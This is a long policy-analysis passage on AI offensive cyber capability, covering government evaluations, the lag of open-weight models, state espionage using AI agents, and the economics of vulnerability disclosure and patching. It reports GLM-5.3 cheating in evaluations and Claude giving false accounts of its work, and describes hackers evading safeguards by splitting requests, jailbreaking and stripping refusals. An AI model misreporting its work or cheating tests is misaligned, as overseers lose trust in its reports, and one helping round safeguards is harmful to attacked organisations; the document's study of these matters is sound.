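In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the institute's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth in a year from almost threefold to about sixfold.

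Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but nobody can say by how much, because the tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limited how much text a model could process per attempt, partly to keep the results measurable. Without the limit, it could not calculate a figure. AISI does not know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

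The research firm Lyptus, working with ten professional security experts, estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates are close enough to make the general pace believable. However, both are based on self-contained exercises, and a model that becomes six times better at those may not improve as much at breaking into a bank's network.

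### Senator Warner's statement

On 11 June 2026, the day before the export order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) traces the quotation to the hearing and to an article in *The Economist* three days later, while TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* credits the Associated Press.

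TechRadar describes the break-in as a controlled exercise, not an attack. When IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no agency had publicly confirmed the claim and nobody had named the systems. "Almost all" may refer only to the systems in the test, which could number five or hundreds. It is also unclear whether the model found new flaws, exploited known ones or guessed passwords. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably had to place the model inside them, much as AISI does.

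Warner named his source, and the source was in a position to know. His statement is therefore decent evidence that the head of the NSA took the model very seriously two months after its announcement, though it is poor evidence of how well a foreign attacker would do from outside against people trying to stop him.

### The sceptics' case

Few sceptics deny that models find real flaws. Some object that Anthropic's evidence was narrower than it looked, because one Firefox result rested largely on two flaws. This is a fair criticism of the Firefox figure as a measure of breadth, since a high count of successes means less if most of them exploit the same weakness. But the rise from 2 successes to 181 still shows a change in skill, and the evidence from the ten fully patched targets and the Linux exploits does not depend on Firefox.

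Others doubted that the skill was special to Mythos. In re-tests, small open-weight models recognised a flaw once someone pointed them to it, and Anthropic's own check of the flaws behind the June export order had a similar result. But pointing a model to the right piece of code removes most of the search, which is the part that takes the most effort in a project with thousands of files. Such a re-test also does not show how often the small model would flag harmless code, or whether it could build an exploit.

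If the sceptics are nevertheless right that someone could get most of the benefit by running a small model over every file and checking the results automatically, then finding flaws is even cheaper than Anthropic claimed. That would strengthen step 2 but weaken step 5, because guarding the strongest models achieves little if weak ones are good enough.

Some security industry insiders called the warnings hype. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks the flaws attackers use, judged AI discovery of flaws "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), though he called its impact real but modest. By his count, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had been published in the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had used one.

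OpenAI's models now do better in a government's tests than Mythos Preview did in April, which rules out the suspicion that all this was one company's marketing. Zero Energy has also answered the complaint that the simulated networks contained a planted route. The objection that the tests did not include an alert security team still stands, because nobody has yet published a comparable test against one. Laboratory tests cannot settle Garrity's objection, which is about harm.

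### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that assign identifiers to software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for all of 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, attributes the count to VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, Garrity's figure for the first half of the year, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

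Garrity calculates the share by dividing the number of flaws newly seen in real attacks, whatever their age, by the number published in the same period. He counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

Even if the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number exploited will rise as more flaws are published. At 1.4%, 100,000 published flaws would mean about 1,400 newly exploited ones, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* counted for 2025. If the share returned to 2.7%, there would be about 2,700, and defenders would have three times as many urgent repairs as in 2025. If attackers instead kept using about a thousand new flaws a year, the share would fall below 1%, and the additional discoveries would mostly mean extra work for people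 who write and install patches.

More flaws will mean more attacks if attackers are short of flaws, but most of the new ones will go unused if attackers are short of people or the old flaws still work well enough. The second explanation better fits the first half of 2026, when attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about the same as in Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. But AI can also do the work of the people attackers lack, and it is too early to judge the autumn's flaws. Among the flaws that attackers do use, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

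Google's researchers get a much lower share, 0.23%, because they count only flaws published in 2026 that they themselves saw attackers use. They still see exploitation growing, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 to 75. The researchers suggest that most of the growth comes from attacks on known flaws, possibly because attackers use AI to study patches.

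The two companies also disagree about whether AI-found flaws are especially dangerous. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. Google found that half of the flaws it attributed to AI let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Both could be right, since a serious flaw does no harm if owners patch it in time. These figures mostly cover flaws that well-meaning researchers found and reported, and they leave out those that spies find with AI and keep secret.

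The share of flaws that are exploited is also a poor measure of danger to a country. A third of the exploited flaws that Garrity counted were in software for running websites, much of it small add-ons. Another flaw as serious as Log4Shell would barely change the percentage, because it would count as only one flaw.

British officials, who see reports of actual incidents, changed their account over the autumn. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses were new, and the agency thought that the tools gave attackers speed, scale and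 persistence at lower cost, but no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. This is evidence that attacks have become cheaper, as step 2 predicts, but not that there has been a wave of attacks through previously unknown flaws.

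## What adversaries can do with AI now, and how far behind they are

Step 3 of the argument is a forecast that adversaries will have strong cyber-capable models soon, though not immediately. Some already do a lot with weaker models, and AI companies have documented part of this activity by monitoring for misuse. It is harder to know how long adversaries will need to match the strongest models. Published estimates range from two to eight months.

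### Two spying campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into "a small number" of these, according to *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic estimated that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, did 80% to 90% of the work.

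The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small requests that each looked reasonable. The agents looked for vulnerabilities, wrote malicious code, stole passwords and extracted data. People supervised the agents and had to keep checking their work because some of Claude's claims about it were false. The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the labour the hackers saved, not how much damage they did.

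Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian operation that had automated even more. It calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone makers.

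Spies normally use a set of hacking tools until security companies learn to recognise it, and then have to build another. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and if any did, they altered, rebuilt and retested it until none did. The new version then went onto throwaway servers, ready for use. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to spot a tool, but an attacker with such a system may be able to replace the tool faster than they can respond.

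The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It used at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to redirect guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to trick the guests into installing malware. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

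The group got in mainly by tricking people into approving its access through their email service's genuine sign-in process, which no patch would have prevented. Software flaws played only a supporting part. The group found flaws in camera-streaming services that let it watch victims' live video, and its toolkit included an iPhone exploit.

Neither campaign used a Mythos-class model. The first came to light five months before Anthropic announced one, and in the hacking cases Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, it found only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in use. Anthropic concludes that AI currently poses more danger by making operations faster and broader, from choosing targets to sorting stolen files, than by writing new exploits. Criminals benefit too. A member of one extortion ring used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than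 40 companies in about 34 hours. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a state, which makes it harder to tell crime from a national security matter.

These accounts come from Anthropic, which picked its most notable cases and can see only what happens on its own service. It would not see a state that ran an open-weight model on the state's own computers. Some of the Russian case has a second source, because Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. The British government's account of this autumn's attacks also agrees with Anthropic's on the main point, that AI has so far made familiar techniques faster and cheaper.

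### Measuring the lag

Outsiders cannot measure the capability lag directly because they cannot test the AI systems that Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies run in private. Evaluators mostly test open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, and compare them with closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. They estimate the lag by finding an earlier closed model with about the same score as the open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases.

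In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few test networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. It estimated the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

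The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

So a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

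CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. But this lag is in overall ability across five equally weighted subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

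CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports hacking separately from overall ability. It matches the model's hacking skill to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the British result on short tasks. The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

All these comparisons matched Chinese models with American ones from before the jump in skill of spring 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint British and American test in July, shows how much that jump widened the gap. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and asked for the most powerful exploit a model could build from each. The best American models were able to run code of their choice on 20 of the 41 on average, while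 Kimi K3 did so on none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the network once in ten attempts.

### What changed in the autumn

Chinese companies took about five months to repeat the spring jump in AI hacking ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released its files after two weeks of safety checks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that models with such skills "have now arrived".

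Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust free rivals, but government testers also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking skill from the research group Epoch AI and estimates a somewhat longer lag than Anthropic's comparison implies.

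The newest measurement, from 8 December, is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, has real-time antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro took it over in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is too small to show which model is better. Each successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). The institute concludes that the lag has "broadly held", while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

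| Open-weight model | Who measured, and on what | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek, on tests it chose | about 2 months |
| | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| | AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months |
| | CAISI, five subjects | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| | AISI, simulated network | nearly 7 months |
| | CAISI, hacking | about 4 months |
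| | CAISI, overall ability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | UK AISI, three new networks | 4 to 5 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by two months on tests that DeepSeek chose itself and by eight months on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, so that a developer could not have trained a model on the answers. CAISI's figure is the more trustworthy measure of general ability, but AISI's figures are more relevant to hacking.

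The gap also depends on the kind of hacking, as skill at finding flaws seems to spread sooner than skill at exploiting them. In June 2026, security researchers rated GLM-5.2 level with Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Yet CAISI gave it 21% on the Chrome exploits, against 57% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 are also uneven. The company says the model beat two leading American models on one test of work with real vulnerabilities, but it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

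Sources disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other work. Epoch AI estimates that they have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026, a shorter lag than it estimates for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's skill. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Scores can be too high if a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke the rules to get some of its answers.

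In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented Tulongfeng, a tool that he called "China's version of Mythos". AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as conceding that Chinese models still had a 20% to 30% gap in basic ability. Zhou said that 360 closed the gap by combining models with security expertise, databases of flaws and automated tools. He compared the result to a professional team, and the American approach to raising one genius hacker.

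360 says that Tulongfeng has found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities have confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify either number. The method is plausible, since Anthropic's researchers also gave their model tools and ran it many times, but a count of flaws found does not measure the tool's ability to exploit them. 360's system is not in the table because no outside evaluator has published a comparable test of it.

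Release dates also make the lag uncertain. The date of the OpenBSD patch implies that Anthropic had a working Mythos Preview some weeks before announcing it. Chinese companies may also hold back stronger models, and Chinese agencies might use those first. The lag for a particular adversary could therefore be longer or shorter than any published figure.

For an attacker on a budget, a model's price may matter more than how many months it lags behind the leading models. AISI estimates from list prices that a full-length run on its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra attempts would help a lot if the weaker model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

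How much a lag matters also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. If progress were faster, the same lead would mean a larger difference in skill.

### How the skill spreads

An adversary whose own AI industry lags can still get a capable model, most easily by downloading one that someone else has released. Among the main adversaries, only China has an AI industry near the frontier, but Russia, Iran, North Korea and any competent gang can download a Chinese open-weight model the day it is released. Running these models takes powerful hardware. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter-class model, so its files would take up about three terabytes at one byte per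 parameter. GLM-5.3 is about a tenth of that size.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the two weeks before the model's open release on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This gave defenders a small, temporary head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or altered the model after release. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. An attacker who has the files can also retrain the model to refuse nothing, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

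Defenders use open models too. According to Axios, the AI company Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because safeguards had kept leading American models from helping. A ban on open models would have deprived Hugging Face of that tool.

Imitation, or distillation, is less visible. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers doing this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

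However, imitation may transfer little hacking skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so someone copying Claude's answers would get few on that subject. This could explain why Kimi K3 did badly on exploits despite doing well on general tests. If so, safeguards slow down imitators as well as attackers.

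But Moonshot soon improved Kimi K3 in another way. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the last stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking data before the open release. The model still matched Mythos 5 in the British test and refused no task. This fits the view of Carlini and colleagues that hacking skill comes with general skill at programming and working alone. However, the British testers used the model through Moonshot's online service, as Faisal notes, and the downloadable files could behave differently.

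The fastest way for an adversary to catch up would be to steal a closed model. Anyone who copied its files would immediately have its full capabilities and could remove its safeguards as easily as those of an open model. The unauthorised users who gained access to Mythos through a vendor could run the model, but there is no public evidence that they took its files, and Anthropic could still cut them off.

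Adversaries can also open an account with an AI service under a false name, or steal one. The extortion ring in Anthropic's report took a victim's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Such users get new models as soon as they go on public sale, though safeguards limit what they can do and the developer may catch them.

### Does a lead at the top protect anyone?

Much of this evidence can be used against step 3. If spies and criminals succeed with ordinary models, their lack of the best ones may matter little. The Russian group needed nothing stronger than Opus to steal from drone makers. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, says that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran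 on a DeepSeek model, although the stronger GLM-5.3 was already available to download.

By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. If anyone can use a model with near-Mythos skill and little happens, then keeping Mythos from adversaries for a few months cannot have prevented much. But a month is a short trial. Volt Typhoon went unnoticed for far longer, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

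A lead in AI still protects well-defended targets. A hotel guest who clicks on a fake update, or a company with an exposed password, can be hacked with a model from last year. Breaking out of a fully patched browser takes a more capable model, as does crossing a network where the owner has installed the updates and runs antivirus software on every machine. In July, only the closed American models could build complete exploits for the Chrome flaws. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the hardest British test network, on every attempt, while UK AISI reports that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could finish it.

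Adversaries' lag in AI matters most to owners who have already done the basic security work, such as a careful bank, a defence ministry or the developers of a browser that billions of people use. It gives almost no protection to a town water utility with old software flaws and shared passwords, because free models can already break in. Both kinds of system matter to national security, but only the first benefits much from restrictions on the strongest models.

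Even that gain is temporary. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, then by about the summer of 2027 anyone will be able to download one that solves Zero Energy.

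## Whether a head start for defenders makes software safer

Step 4 of the argument is that defenders can use their head start to remove more danger than they create. The rest of the case depends on this step, because a lead of several months helps little if defenders spend it finding flaws that nobody fixes. Long before AI could find flaws, security researchers disagreed about whether looking for them made software safer.

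### Few flaws or many

The value of letting defenders search first depends on how many exploitable flaws a program has and how often two searchers find the same ones. If a program has ten flaws, a defender who finds and repairs eight leaves an attacker with two. If it has ten thousand, repairing eight achieves almost nothing, because an attacker who also finds eight will almost certainly find eight different ones.

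Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out in the mid-2000s when someone who has found a flaw should report it. Reporting has a cost, because the patch tells every attacker about the flaw and many owners install it late. Call the damage from these attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no damage at all. But with some probability p, an attacker finds the same flaw and uses it secretly, doing damage C_priv. Eventually someone notices, the maker publishes a patch, and the public damage follows anyway. So reporting reduces the expected damage only if

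p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, p has to be more than one half.

To estimate p, Rescorla tested whether people find fewer flaws in a program as it ages, as they should if its flaws are running out. He examined four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in any. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is tiny and reporting may do more harm than good. But he had only 39 to 111 flaws per system, too few to rule out a slow decline. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) did find a decline in OpenBSD and estimated its rate. Later work with more data showed that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had thought.

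The best evidence on overlap from before AI comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American think tank RAND of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and published 0.87% of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

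With p at 5.76%, Rescorla's condition holds only if secret attacks would do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones. Few ordinary criminals could make secret attacks that much more damaging, but a hostile state might if it saved a flaw in power company equipment for the first day of a war.

The RAND figures have weaknesses. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that exploits last closer to one year on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study counts flaws that became public, while critics of secrecy mostly worry about adversaries who find the same flaw and tell nobody.

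Ablon and Bogart also give two possible reasons for the low overlap, and the value of a head start depends heavily on which is right. Flaws may be so numerous that there is usually another one to find, in which case repairing a few thousand achieves little. Or they may be very hard to find, in which case a model that finds them could use up a supply that attackers can't easily replace.

### When both sides search harder

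Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

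If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, and falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side can find about half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

The same formula can show the effect of a head start, using invented numbers. If each side could find two of the ten flaws before AI, the attacker would have 1.6 usable zero-days. When defenders get a model that finds six, that figure falls to 0.8. When the attacker gets the same model, it rises to 2.4. Defenders would have to find more than seven of the ten flaws to end up better off than they were before AI. In this example, a head start that defenders use only halfway helps them for a few months and then leaves them worse off than before.

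This result changes if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because the defender's discoveries then remove more of what the attacker would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought in 2019 that automated tools might overlap more than human searchers do, and there are signs that they were right. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often as models improve, but gives no rate. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it.

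By November 2026, Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries in its public list of findings as duplicates, but these are weak evidence that others had found the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had already listed, whereas VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats duplicates as flaws that someone else found first. A better test would be to run a Chinese open-weight model on the same code and count how many of Anthropic's unpublished findings it reproduces.

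AI affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. More overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find raises p, which favours reporting. Rescorla also cites research showing that break-ins are fairly rare when attackers have only a description of a flaw, and increase dramatically once they have a tool to exploit it. A model that can write this tool in an afternoon therefore raises C_pub, which favours not reporting unless owners also install patches faster.

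### A worked example

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, someone must also write a patch, and owners must install it.

In an invented example, an attacker's model could find 10,000 flaws in the software that a country relies on. During their head start, defenders find 60% of them, makers patch half of those, and 70% of users install each patch. If each flaw on each user's system counts as one unit of exposure, total exposure falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. Another 9% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3) belongs to users who have not installed the published patches, which attackers can study to learn where the flaws are. The remaining 70% is unchanged and comes from the 4,000 flaws that defenders never found and the 3,000 that they found but makers did not fix.

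| Change to the example | Exposure removed | Exposure left where a patch is public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% |
| Defenders find every flaw | 35% | 15% |
| Makers patch every flaw that defenders find | 42% | 18% |
| Every user installs every patch | 30% | 0% |
| Makers patch only a tenth of what defenders find | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Only a tenth of users install each patch | 3% | 27% |

The three percentages multiply, so the lowest one, patching, limits the result most. If makers can patch only a tenth of what defenders find, even a perfect search removes just 7% of the exposure. Only better installation of patches also reduces the exposure that remains after a patch is public.

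Whether the 9% outweighs the 21% depends on what attackers would have found without the patches. For a single flaw, let r be the chance that attackers find it without the patch's help, and i the share of users who install the patch. Without a patch, attackers who find the flaw can reach every user, so the expected share of users exposed is r. With a patch, attackers are certain to learn of the flaw but can reach only the 1 − i who haven't installed it. The patch helps if r is greater than 1 − i. If 70% of users install it, for example, it helps only if attackers had more than a 30% chance of finding the flaw anyway.

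If r is only 5.76%, RAND's figure, more than 94% of users must install the patch before it reduces the danger by this measure. During a head start, r is low because adversaries don't yet have the model. It rises once they get the model, but by then most users may have installed the patch. So publishing a patch can be the right decision even if it increases the danger for some weeks.

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which attackers exploit every patch they see, but VulnCheck found that they had used only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. The calculation also treats all users alike, although owners who are slow to install patches bear most of the added risk. A defence ministry that installs patches on the first day gains from every one, because attackers could have used the flaw against it while the flaw was secret and hardly can once it is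 patched.

A 21% fall in exposure also need not mean 21% fewer break-ins because the effect of patching depends on how many flaws an attacker needs. If any one of ten flaws would let an attacker into a system, defenders need about a 99% chance of closing each one to keep him out nine times in ten. But attackers often have to combine several flaws to break into a well-defended system. If an exploit needs three particular flaws and each has an independent 21% chance of being closed, the exploit survives only 49% of the time (0.79 cubed), unless the attacker has substitutes for the closed flaws. Modest patching may therefore help a browser a lot but do little for a badly run network.

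### From finding to installing

Finding flaws is now the easy part of making software safer. By late May 2026, about the first 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot check most of these numbers, because partners rarely publish what they find in their own code.

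Firefox is the best public example of defenders using a head start well. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, nearly a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws for a single version, Firefox 150. Mozilla controls the code and employs people to repair it, and most copies of Firefox update automatically. For such software, the patching and installation rates in the example could both be close to 100%.

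Most free software has no such owner. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its public dashboard (Anthropic 2026) shows how far each finding has progressed. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures for reports and patches in May, soon after it appeared.

| Stage, open-source projects only | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
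|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but projects had patched less than 2% of everything the models had flagged.

Much of the delay comes before anyone writes a patch. Outside security firms must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real, though that 94% includes duplicates and flaws that the projects will probably never fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months. At that rate, reviewing the rest of the November list would take more than two years. Open-weight models trail the leading models by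 4 to 7 months, so defenders cannot finish the list during a head start. They can only prioritize well, and Anthropic does put the findings that look most serious first.

Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue by sending some reports to projects without an independent check, which leaves the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. He had assessed 34 of them by early November, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that the 94% rate for reviewed findings may not apply to unreviewed ones.

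VulnCheck's review of the same programme found fewer fixes. It counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to projects. Only 15 of the fixes were new since early September, while the models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in that period. Neither company explains why the list shows 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. The list may lag behind because Anthropic reveals details only after a waiting period. On either count, projects have not patched the great majority of reported flaws.

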